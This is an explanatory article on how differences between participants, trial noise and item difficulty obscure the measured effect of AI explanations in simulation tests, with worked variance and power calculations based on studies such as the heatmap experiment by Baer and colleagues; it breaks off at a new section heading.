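# Why differences between participants can hide the effect of AI explanations in simulation tests

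## What a simulation test measures

A simulation test is an experiment in which people predict what an AI model will output. Researchers compare the predictions with the model's actual outputs, usually to find out whether an explanation of the model made the predictions more accurate. The explanation may be a list of the words that most influenced a decision, a heatmap over a graph, or a few sentences that a language model generates to explain its answer. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops these explanations, have run simulation tests on models that classify film reviews, estimate apartment prices and answer general-knowledge questions. The results are often hard to interpret because people differ a great deal in how well they predict a model, whatever help they get. If an explanation adds two or three correct predictions in a hundred, the improvement is easy to miss when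 participants' scores can differ by forty points.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed measuring explanations this way in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They thought the field relied too much on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers inferred that people must understand a system because it was useful in practice. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as decision trees, and looked for the best model within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human, so the evidence had to come from humans at some point. The most direct evidence would come from experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation, but such experiments cost a lot. Prediction tasks are cheaper because lay people can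 do them, and they keep something essential of the real situation. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call this a minimal requirement, since an explanation that cannot help people predict a model in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve decisions outside it.

### The two tasks

In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output on a given input. Suppose a model approves or refuses loans. A participant first studies a dozen past applications with the model's decisions, and perhaps an explanation of each decision. The participant then reads about a new applicant, who earns 30,000 a year, owes 12,000 and has held the same job for five years, and predicts whether the model will approve the loan.

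In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees what the model did with one input and must predict what it will do with a changed version. For example, the model has refused the applicant above, and the explanation names debt as the main reason. The participant must predict whether the model would still refuse if the applicant owed 2,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a slightly different task, in which people work out which change would produce a desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, a comparison of five explanation techniques, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead had people predict the output for an edited input, because predictions are easier to collect and score than people's own edits. Most later work follows them.

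In a simulation test, participants predict a model's outputs on a set of inputs, called items. Simulation accuracy is the share of a participant's predictions that match the model's actual outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. If the model labels a hostile film review as positive, "positive" is the correct prediction. Participants easily lose sight of this, so researchers explain it to them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) described the language model to participants as a "robot" that answers yes/no questions, and told them to predict the robot's answer, not the answer they thought was right.

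### The unexplained baseline

The quantity of interest is the explanation effect, the difference in mean simulation accuracy between people with and without an explanation:

explanation effect = mean accuracy with the explanation − mean accuracy without it

The effect of explanations should be measured against the accuracy of people who saw the same examples without them, because people can learn a good deal about a model from examples alone. Suppose that people who studied a dozen loan applications, with the model's decisions and explanations, predict 70% of its decisions correctly. If others who studied the same dozen applications and decisions without explanations reach 67%, the explanation effect is 3 points, not the 20 points by which the first group beat the 50% expected from guessing between two outcomes. The same subtraction can also be used to compare two explanations with each other.

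The predictions made without explanations can come from a separate control group or from the same people at an earlier stage. Hong and Roth had the same 28 participants predict the model's answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Mean accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. According to Hase and Bansal, no study before theirs had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them.

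Without such a baseline, even a careful experiment can leave some questions unanswered. Baer and colleagues gave heatmaps to all 200 of their participants and varied how accurately the heatmap marked the part of a curve that had decided the AI's classification. When the heatmap overlapped with only 70% or 55% of that part, people predicted the classification little better than chance. Because nobody worked without a heatmap, the results don't show whether those heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

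### How a test goes wrong

An explanation can contain the answer that participants are asked to predict. LIME, a widely used technique, approximates a model around one input with a simple weighted sum, and its explanations include a predicted probability for the output. If participants see that probability next to the item, they only have to read off the answer. Explanations in ordinary language can also give the answer away. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to guess the output from the explanation alone. They estimated that explanations written by humans gave the answer away about 85% of the time in one dataset and about 97% in another. They did not count this as a fault in the explanations, since people who justify a conclusion tend to mention it. However, a test is flawed if it scores readers for repeating the conclusion.

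One remedy is to explain some examples and test people on others. The problem is smaller in counterfactual simulation because the explanation is for the original input, whose output the participant already knows. Baer and colleagues kept the heatmap on screen during the test but designed it so that it did not reveal the answer by itself. It showed where on the curve the deciding feature was, but the participant still had to see whether that feature was a peak or a valley.

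The choice of items can also spoil a test. If a model classifies every film review correctly, participants can predict its output by judging the reviews themselves, without knowing anything about the model. If the model is right on 90% of the items, this strategy still scores 90%, which leaves almost no room for an explanation to raise the score. Hase and Bansal therefore chose items so that the model was right on half of them, which lowers the strategy's score to 50%. In their counterfactual items, the edit changed the model's output half the time, so participants gained nothing by repeating the original output.

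How much this matters depends on what participants know. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the simulated AI was always right, but the test still worked because the curves were artificial, so nobody could classify them from experience. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, participants could see the true share of fat in a plate of food when they predicted whether an AI would judge it to exceed a certain share. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always gave the true answer would have scored 75%, more than the 64% that participants averaged.

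### Ratings and decisions are something else

People's opinions of an explanation do not track simulation accuracy well, though asking for them is far simpler than running a simulation test. In Hong and Roth's study, confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale while accuracy rose by 2 points. Baer and colleagues found that 40% of the people with the 70% heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's mean accuracy was 54.4% and chance was 50%. Buçinca and colleagues compared an explanation that showed four similar plates with one that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People predicted the AI with 64% accuracy in both cases, but 62% of them preferred the version with the similar plates.

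Simulation accuracy is also distinct from task accuracy, which is how well people decide with the model's advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both on the same apartments. Participants first guessed what price a model would predict, and the distance between this guess and the model's prediction is the simulation error. They then saw the prediction and estimated the selling price themselves, and the distance between this estimate and the real price is the task error. People who saw the workings of a model with only two inputs had the lowest simulation error, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an opaque eight-input model, even though doing so would have helped them. When the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a model's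 workings corrected it less than people who could not.

Explanations that do equally well in a simulation test can also differ in how much they help people make decisions. The similar plates and the ingredient list had tied at 64% in Buçinca and colleagues' simulation test. When people made the fat judgement themselves and the AI's advice was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient list. The researchers suspect that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. A simulation test thus measures whether people can anticipate a model when they pay attention to it, which is useful to know but does not replace a test of decisions.

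### Spread and precision

Suppose that ten people each predict the loan model on 20 items, and that their scores, in per cent, are

35, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 80, 90, 95

The mean is 65. The standard deviation expresses how far the scores typically lie from it. To compute it, we square each score's distance from the mean, add the squares to get 3,600, divide by one less than the number of people to get 400, and take the square root, which gives 20 points. Part of that spread is luck, since 20 items are few, but these people's scores did differ widely.

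The standard error estimates how far the mean of 65 might be from the mean that a very large number of similar people would get. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, here 20/√10, or 6.3 points. Researchers use it to calculate the 95% confidence interval, a range constructed so that, if they repeated the study many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true mean. In large samples, the interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the sample mean. With ten people, the multiple is slightly larger, 2.26, so the interval runs from 51 to 79.

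If 1,000 such people are tested, their standard deviation will again be close to 20, because they are no more alike, but the standard error will fall to 0.6. Altman and Bland (2005), in *Standard deviations and standard errors*, explain that the standard deviation describes data, while the standard error is used to draw inferences from them, and note that the two terms are often confused. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, showed in three randomised experiments that readers, including specialists, can badly misjudge how predictable individual outcomes are when they see only the precision of an average. A paper that reports a mean of 65 with a standard error of 0.6 may lead readers to think that everybody scored about 65.

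Researchers estimate an explanation effect by comparing two means, using either a between-subjects or a within-subject design. In a between-subjects design, each participant is tested in only one condition. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 people to five conditions in their first experiment, so every comparison between conditions also compares different people. In a within-subject design, each participant is tested in every condition being compared. In the prediction task of Buçinca and colleagues, for example, 183 people saw one type of explanation for 12 plates and the other type for another 12.

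Before collecting data, researchers can calculate a design's statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per condition and assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which gave them 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points. But scores among people with fully correct heatmaps had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. People with 85% heatmaps scored 6.6 points lower on average, with a confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, a range that includes both a large loss and no loss at all.

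Most explanations probably make a difference of less than 6.6 points. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and people's scores have a standard deviation of 20, as in the invented example. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with the explanation outscores a randomly chosen person without it about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the explanation had no effect. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of each mean is 2.8 points and that of the difference between them is 4.0, which is larger than the effect. A study that observed a gain of exactly 3 points would report a confidence interval from about −5 to 11. A study of this size has about a one in nine chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

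## Where the spread in scores comes from

A score on 20 items is only a rough measure of how well someone predicts a model. In the loan test, a participant who would predict 70% of the model's decisions correctly in the long run will score between 50% and 85% on 20 applications about 95% of the time. If two people with this same ability take the test, one may get 11 predictions right and the other 16.

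This chance variation, called trial noise, is one of four sources of spread. People also differ in their true simulation accuracy, the share of items they would get right on an endless test. The variance of these true accuracies is the between-participant variance, τ². Items differ in difficulty, which matters most when participants receive different items. An explanation may also help some people more than others, and the variance of these individual gains is the variation in benefit, ω². Scores mix all four sources. Separating them is useful because a longer test reduces trial noise but not the differences in people's skill.

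### How much of the spread is chance

Suppose a person's true accuracy is p, written as a fraction, so that 65% is 0.65. Each answer counts as 1 if it matches the model's output and 0 if it does not, so a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). A score is the average of k such answers. If the answers are independent, averaging divides the variance by k, so the person's score varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/k.

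Across people, p has a mean of μ and a variance of τ². The group's trial noise is the average of p(1 − p)/k over its members. The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p, which is μ, minus the average of p². Since a variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, the average of p² must be μ² + τ². That leaves μ − μ² − τ², or μ(1 − μ) − τ². Adding the variance of the true accuracies themselves gives the variance of the observed scores:

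variance of scores = τ² + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/k

The first term is the real difference between people, and the second is trial noise. τ² also appears in the second term, with a minus sign, because people whose true accuracy is far from 50% answer more consistently, and someone who always predicts correctly has no trial noise.

The formula also works in reverse. Most papers report the mean, the standard deviation s and the number of items, which is enough to estimate τ²:

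τ² = (k × s² − μ(1 − μ))/(k − 1)

The ten people in the invented loan test had a mean score of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.20 on 20 items. The estimated variance in true skill, τ², is therefore (0.80 − 0.2275)/19, or 0.030, which gives a standard deviation τ of about 17 points. Trial noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The variances of these two sources add up to the observed variance, but their standard deviations do not add up to 20 points. True differences in skill account for about three quarters of the variance in this group, though ten people are too few for a reliable estimate.

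Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, give a version of the formula that applies to any kind of measurement. The variance of people's averages is the variance between people, plus the typical variance within a person divided by the number of trials. They reanalysed data from eight kinds of experiment in psychology and neuroscience, including reaction times and brain recordings, and in every case the variance within a person was larger than the variance between people. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports much the same from 24 studies of how well people suppress an automatic response, where the standard deviation of trial noise was several times that of the true differences between people. Researchers need the individual trials to work out the variance within a person for reaction times, but for answers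 that are either right or wrong they can calculate it from the mean and τ², so the summary figures in a paper are enough.

The formula assumes that a person's accuracy stays the same throughout the test, but accuracy can change as people learn. Baker and colleagues reanalysed a gambling task in which 504 people each picked 100 cards from four decks, two of which paid better. People favoured the worse decks for about the first 20 picks and the better ones by the last 40. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. If participants follow a hunch for several items and then drop it, their correct answers come in runs. Scores then vary more than the formula allows for, and the estimate of τ² is too high.

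### Easy and hard items

Trial noise is smaller when items differ in difficulty, if the participant's average chance of being right stays the same. Suppose a participant has a 90% chance of being right on ten of the loan applications and a 40% chance on the other ten, for an average of 65%. The variance of a single answer is 0.09 on the easy applications and 0.24 on the hard ones, or 0.165 on average. If the chance were 65% on all 20 applications, the variance would be 0.2275. The difference in difficulty therefore lowers the standard deviation of trial noise from 10.7 points to 9.1. In general, if v is the variance of a person's chances across k items, the variance of the trial noise falls by v/k.

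When everyone answers the same items, the formula overstates trial noise and understates τ². If each participant instead gets a separate random selection from a large pool, some people get easier sets than others. This variation adds back exactly the missing v/k, so the formula is correct without adjustment.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that tested decisions rather than simulation, shows how much items can matter. With advice from an AI, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Mean accuracy in the four conditions ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, and participants' scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. With a mean of 64% and 16 items, the formula gives 12.0 points of trial noise even if all participants are equally good, so the scores varied less than expected from chance alone.

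The choice of items accounts for this. Every participant saw 12 cars on which the AI was right and 4 on which it was wrong, and people answered correctly about 72% of the time on the 12 but only 39% on the 4. Allowing for that difference lowers the expected trial noise to 11.4 points, almost exactly the observed spread. In a statistical model of the individual answers, the variance between participants was also practically zero, while the cars differed a great deal. If people judge an average car correctly 65% of the time, the model implies that they would be right about 42% of the time on a car one standard deviation harder and 82% on a car one standard deviation easier.

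People and items can also matter about equally. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, asked 99 people whether a delivery robot's planned route was the best one for someone with given priorities. Each person judged three of 48 problems. The researchers used a mixed-effects model to estimate the variance between participants and the variance between problems together. The variance was 0.25 between participants and 0.29 between problems, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Someone with a 70% chance of answering an average problem correctly would have a 58% chance on a problem one standard deviation harder. A participant one standard deviation weaker would have a 59% chance on the average problem. These variances are rough estimates because each person gave only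 three answers.

### Explanations that help some people more than others

An explanation that adds five points to everybody's true accuracy does not change the variance between participants, but one that adds 15 points for some people and nothing for others usually does. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020) used this principle in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* to look for patients who benefit much more than average from antidepressants. In 169 trials with 58,687 patients, they found that improvement varied almost exactly as much on the drug as on placebo, with a ratio of 1.01 between the standard deviations.

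They also give a formula that carries over to simulation tests. Write τ₀² for the variance of true accuracy without an explanation, and ρ for the correlation between a person's accuracy without the explanation and the benefit that the person gets from it. Then:

variance of true accuracy with the explanation = τ₀² + ω² + 2ρτ₀ω

If the benefit is unrelated to prior accuracy, ρ is zero and uneven benefits always increase the spread. For example, with τ₀ at 10 points and ω at 15, the standard deviation of true accuracy rises from 10 points to 18. It is larger still if the best predictors benefit most, and smaller if the weakest benefit most, because they catch up with the others. With ρ at −0.75, it stays at 10 points even though people benefit very unequally. Equal spreads with and without an explanation are therefore weak evidence that everybody benefits equally. Volkmann and colleagues could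 not rule out large differences in benefit for the same reason, although they considered them unlikely.

If researchers test each person with and without the explanation, the spread in observed gains reflects the trial noise of two scores as well as differences in true gains. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, which concerns people's tendency to believe statements they have seen before, separates the two with a model in which each person has a true effect and single answers scatter around it. The variance of the true effects corresponds to ω². In a simulation test with 20 items in each condition and a mean accuracy of 65%, observed gains would have a standard deviation of about 15 points even if every participant truly gained the same amount.

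### An experiment with four levels of correctness

In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, the explanation changed the spread of scores as well as the mean. Each curve was a random walk, a line that drifts up and down by chance, with one peak or valley added somewhere along it. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. Because the random walk produced peaks and valleys of similar size, participants needed the heatmap to find the added one.

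The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, were randomly assigned to one of four levels of correctness. The heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the added feature, and the rest of the heatmap covered a neighbouring part of the curve that was irrelevant to the class. Participants first predicted the class of 20 training curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted the class of 20 test curves without feedback, and only these predictions counted towards the score.

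Mean accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at the 85% level, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The standard deviations fell in the same order, from 23.7 points to 17.9, 13.1 and 12.5.

The researchers treated a loss of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 predictions, as large enough to matter. For each comparison, they tested whether the less correct heatmaps reduced accuracy at all and whether the data ruled out a loss of 10 points or more. Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at the 70% level and 16.5 points lower at 55%, and both losses were statistically significant. The loss of 8.1 points between the 85% and 70% levels was also significant. Only the comparison between the 100% and 85% levels was inconclusive, because the loss of 6.6 points was not statistically significant but the data did not rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

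Baer and colleagues think the high variance in the two most correct conditions probably contributed to this result, and the figures support this. The standard error of the difference was 4.2 points between the 100% and 85% levels, but only 3.1 points between the 85% and 70% levels, with almost the same number of people. With a standard error of 3.1 points, a loss of 6.6 points would have been significant too.

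The variance was highest under fully correct heatmaps because the participants there formed two clusters. Of the 51 people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, which someone guessing would do less than once in 100 attempts. Many of the others scored near 50%. At 85% correctness, some people still scored high, but there were no clear clusters. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, while the rest stayed near chance.

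The participants' descriptions of the AI's rule are consistent with this. Under fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 23 high scorers mentioned peaks or valleys when asked what pattern the AI used, compared with 2 of the other 28 participants. The other 11 high scorers named the wrong feature or no pattern, though they had evidently learned something that let them predict the AI. Baer and colleagues could not explain why so many people stayed near chance even with fully correct heatmaps. Some may not have understood what a heatmap was for, since 6 of the 51 described only the highlighting and not the curve beneath it.

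### Dividing the observed spread

The estimates below use the variance formula for each condition, with k = 20. The means and standard deviations come from Baer and colleagues, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Heatmap correctness | People | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation of scores (points) | Trial noise (points) | True differences, τ (points) | Share of variance from true differences |
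|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 23.7 | 9.1 | 21.9 | 85% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 67% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 29% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 21% |

Trial noise is similar in all four conditions, but τ, the spread between participants, is nearly four times as large with fully correct heatmaps as with the least correct ones. With unlimited trials, the standard deviation of scores would fall only from 23.7 points to 21.9 in the 100% condition, but by more than half in the 55% condition.

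Differences in item difficulty would change the estimate for the 100% condition only slightly. If some curves were harder than others and everyone saw the same ones, the trial noise was lower than 9.1 points and τ was higher than 21.9. But even with no trial noise, τ could not exceed the observed standard deviation of 23.7. The estimate for the 55% condition is much less certain. If 48 people all guessed, their scores would have a standard deviation of 12.5 points or more in about one study in nine, so there may have been no true differences between participants in that group.

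The two clusters can account for nearly all of the true differences under fully correct heatmaps. Suppose that 23 of the 51 people had a true accuracy of 92% and that the other 28 guessed. The mean would be 69%, as observed, τ would be 21 points, and scores on a 20-item test would have a standard deviation of about 23 points. If the heatmap had instead brought every participant to a true accuracy of 69%, the mean would be the same, but the standard deviation would be only about 10 points. An explanation that helps only some people therefore increases the spread in scores, which makes its effect harder to detect.

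The same happens when the average effect is small. Suppose people guess without an explanation, and the explanation raises one person in ten to 92% accuracy while the other nine continue to guess. Mean accuracy rises by about 4 points. The standard deviation of scores on 20 items rises from 11 points to 17, but it would have stayed at 11 if everybody had gained 4 points. The required number of participants grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a study needs considerably more participants when the gain is uneven.

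In planning, Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which is the standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 35% and 95%. They considered this a cautious assumption. But under fully correct heatmaps, many people scored near one end or the other, and scores in two clusters far apart have a larger standard deviation than scores spread evenly over the same range.

The experiment also gives a lower limit on how much the benefit varied between people, even though each participant saw only one level of correctness. Because the groups were formed at random, the 55% group shows roughly how people in the 100% group would have done with the least correct heatmaps. The standard deviation of true accuracy (τ) was 5.8 points in one group and 21.9 in the other. Under the formula from Volkmann and colleagues, the standard deviation of the benefit (ω) must be at least the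 difference between these values, about 16 points, whatever the correlation between accuracy and benefit. That is about as large as the average benefit of the fully correct heatmaps over the least correct ones, which was 16.5 points. The limit is itself an estimate because it depends on the two estimates of τ, but a nearly uniform benefit would be hard to reconcile with the two clusters.

### Floors and ceilings

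The group that learned least, which saw the 55% heatmaps, had the smallest standard deviation in the table. Its scores were uniform because hardly anyone could predict the AI, so the small spread doesn't mean that the test worked best with those heatmaps.

Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, describe how the mean restricts the standard deviation on a scale with fixed limits. When the mean is at either end, everyone must have the same score, so the standard deviation is zero. The standard deviation can be largest when the mean is at the centre. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, so scores can vary most when their mean is near 50%.

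Scores did vary between people in the gambling task. People picked from the good decks 54% of the time on average, close to the mean accuracy with the 70% heatmaps, but the standard deviation was 16 points. Baker and colleagues estimated that it would still be 15 points without trial noise. The average hid the fact that some people picked mostly from the good decks and others mostly from the bad ones.

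In a forward simulation test with two equally common outcomes, accuracy has a practical floor of 50%, because people who have learned nothing guess, and few remain systematically wrong after 20 rounds of feedback. If all true accuracies lie between 50% and 100%, with mean μ, then τ² cannot exceed (1 − μ)(μ − 0.5). The limit for τ is 11 points when the mean is 52.5% and 24 points when it is 69%, not far above the 21.9 estimated for the fully correct heatmaps. The limit is highest, at 25 points, when the mean is 75%.

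Near the floor, almost all of the variance is trial noise, which researchers can make as small as they like by adding items. If everyone guesses, the scores have a standard deviation of 11 points on 20 items, 5 points on 100 items and less than 2 on 1,000. The averages would be very precise but contain no information about the explanation. Researchers can check whether a small spread is a good sign by comparing the observed variance with μ(1 − μ)/k, the variance that equally skilled participants would produce on equally difficult items. If the two are close and the mean is near chance, the participants were probably guessing.

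The floor also makes the two least correct conditions hard to compare. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower at the 55% level than at 70%, with a confidence interval from 7.0 points lower to 3.2 points higher. Baer and colleagues ruled out a loss of 10 points and concluded that there was no meaningful difference. But people with the 70% heatmaps were only 4.4 points above chance on average, so a 10-point loss would have put them well below chance. The result is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that heatmaps are of little use for this task below some threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, but it is not good evidence that the 55% and 70% heatmaps are equally informative. With more training, or with curves on which the added feature stood out more, people might have done better with one than with the other.

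The spread also shrinks near the top of the scale, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If everyone's true accuracy lies between 90% and 100% and the mean is 95%, τ cannot exceed 5 points. The effective ceiling may be lower than 100%. Baer and colleagues note that the random walk could partly hide the added peak or valley, so even somebody who knew the rule would misjudge some curves.

A smaller spread makes a given difference easier to detect. Fünderich and colleagues calculated that a study with 192 people in total has about 80% power or more to detect a half-point difference at the very top of a seven-point scale, but may have less than 25% power to detect the same difference in the middle. But researchers who run simulation tests cannot gain much by choosing very easy items to reduce the spread, because such items leave an explanation little room to raise the score.

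## Who predicts well and who benefits: lay people, experts and individual differences

People differ in how well they predict a model unaided and in how much an explanation helps them. These differences are easy to confuse because both spread out the scores, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose four people predict the loan model's outputs, first without an explanation and then with one, on tests long enough to make trial noise negligible. The table shows their true accuracy, in per cent, in two invented cases.

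| Person | Skill varies: without | with | gain | Benefit varies: without | with | gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 55 | +5 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Ben | 60 | 65 | +5 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Carla | 70 | 75 | +5 | 65 | 70 | +5 |
| Dan | 80 | 85 | +5 | 65 | 85 | +20 |
| Mean | 65 | 70 | +5 | 65 | 70 | +5 |

The explanation raises accuracy by 5 points on average in both cases. In the first, accuracy without the explanation has a standard deviation of 13 points, but everybody gains the same amount. In the second, all four participants are equally accurate without the explanation, but their gains have a standard deviation of 11 points. A bank that wanted accurate predictions should give everybody the explanation in the first case, but withhold it from Ana in the second.

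Real groups usually differ both in how well they predict a model and in how much explanations help them, but evidence of one difference isn't evidence of the other. If engineers predict a model better than lay people, for instance, that doesn't show whether explanations help engineers more or less.

### Knowledge of machine learning

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, expected people who work with models to be better at predicting them, and tested this on an image-recognition network. Such a network contains many feature maps, groups of units that respond to a particular pattern, such as stripes or a dog's face. Participants saw reference images that showed what one feature map responds to, then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. This is forward simulation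 of a part inside the model instead of its final output. The reference images were photographs in half of the questions and synthetic images in the other half, generated by an algorithm to activate the feature map as much as possible.

Borowski and colleagues compared 10 experts with 13 lay people. Each participant answered 160 questions. The experts knew this type of network, and most also knew the technique behind the synthetic images. The researchers described the reference images to the lay people as the "favorite images" of a "computer program". The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .44). The researchers concluded that the task does not require extensive experience with such networks, and suggested that future studies could recruit larger groups of lay people instead of selected experts.

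A p-value of .44 means that if experts and lay people were equally good on average, 44% of such studies would find a gap at least as large as the observed one. The result is therefore compatible with both equality and a real gap. Calculated from the published test statistic, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 times the observed gap in the opposite direction to about 3.7 times the gap in the same direction. For example, if the experts had scored 2 points higher, the interval would run from 3 points lower to 7 points higher. An advantage of 7 points would be larger than most explanation effects. In this example, the data would rule out a gap of 10 points, which Baer and colleagues treated as important, but not a gap of 5.

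Experts and lay people both did better with photographs than with synthetic images, and the size of this advantage did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .53). Because everyone worked with both kinds of image, differences in general skill cancel out of this comparison, so the experiment measured benefit much more precisely than skill. The published statistics imply, at the 95% confidence level, that the advantage differed between the groups by no more than about a third of its average size.

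Participants may also have differed too little in skill for expertise to explain much. With nine synthetic images of each kind as reference, they averaged 72% on 20 questions. The error bars imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is about what trial noise alone would produce. The task mainly requires comparing pictures, which lay people do all the time. Knowledge of machine learning could matter more when the explanation is a technical chart.

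Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) looked at several participant characteristics together in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained AI agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and had to say which goal the agent was pursuing. The task resembles a simulation test, except that people infer what a model is trying to achieve instead of predicting its next output. The 100 participants answered four questions with each of four types of explanation, and guessing would give 25% accuracy. They were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7% with a description of its next action and 22.5% with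 a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence that action.

Participants differed in skill, at least with the video. Nine got none of the four video questions right and 11 got all four. If everyone had had the same chance of answering correctly, about five would have got none right and about eight would have got all four. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points for true accuracy, but this estimate is rough because each person answered only four questions.

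The researchers then tried to predict each person's overall accuracy from age, gender, education and prior knowledge of AI and of the game. Together these characteristics explained 22% of the variance in accuracy (R² = .221). Towers and colleagues concluded that none of them predicted performance, but this result does not justify that conclusion. If the regression had five predictors, then with 100 people, irrelevant predictors would produce an R² of only about .05 on average, so there was probably some real relationship. Part of the variance is also trial noise, which no characteristic can predict. If noise made up half the variance, the same characteristics could explain up to 44% of the variance in true accuracy. Even so, most of the difference between people remained unexplained, and we cannot tell from a single R² which characteristic mattered.

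### Doctors and other professionals

Knowledge of the subject matter is a different kind of expertise. A radiologist may know little about neural networks but a lot about the X-rays they classify. This knowledge could help or hurt in a simulation test. A doctor who sees that an X-ray shows no pneumonia will predict the model's output well if the model is usually right, but badly on the cases where it errs.

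Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) thought that asking people to predict the model was of limited use in radiology, where predictions are highly nuanced and explanations complex. So in *Fool Me Once?* they tested the decisions of 85 doctors and medical students instead. Each participant judged whether a finding suggested by an AI was present in each of 80 chest X-rays. For 20 X-rays the suggestion had no explanation, and for the others it had a heatmap, a text or both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

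In a mixed-effects model of the answers, the variance in log-odds was 0.059 between participants and 0.295 between X-rays, so the chance of a correct judgement depended more on the X-ray than on the participant. If a typical participant had a 70% chance of judging a typical X-ray correctly, a participant one standard deviation weaker would have a 65% chance, and one a standard deviation stronger would have a 75% chance. The typical participant's chance would be 58% on an X-ray one standard deviation harder and 80% on one a standard deviation easier. The variance between participants was about a quarter of what Sukkerd and colleagues estimated for lay people who judged a delivery robot's routes, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

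Recruitment may be one reason the differences were modest. Kayser and colleagues looked for people with training in reading chest X-rays who were not specialist radiologists, because they considered this group the most likely to use such a system and benefit from it. A sample that included both specialists and people without medical training would have varied more. The researchers also doubled the pay of the best 20% of participants, which probably reduced differences in effort.

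Expertise can also affect how far people follow an AI's advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, people with less investment expertise moved further towards the AI's recommendation and felt more influenced by it, although people with more expertise rated the AI higher on moral trust. A tendency to follow advice raises accuracy in a decision task when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong, but it does not directly help someone predict the AI's output. Differences between experts and lay people in decision studies may therefore not carry over to simulation tests.

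Eighty-five clinicians is a large sample for research with professionals. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) interviewed two doctors, a cardiologist and an internist, about a language model the team had trained to point out evidence that an earlier recommendation had missed. The doctors made useful criticisms, but two people are too few to show how much doctors differ. The cardiologist noticed that the model had overlooked a patient's history of heart problems, and the internist thought that some of its hints in another case might only repeat what the original prediction implied.

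Ten experts also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between people. If their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 7 to 18 points, assuming a normal distribution. With 85 people, it would run from about 9 to 12. The required number of participants depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who plans a study from a pilot with ten experts may need anything from half to more than three times as many as calculated. The average of a small group of experts also may not hold for other hospitals or levels of training. Asking each expert more questions reduces trial noise but doesn't solve this problem.

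### Effort, memory and strategy

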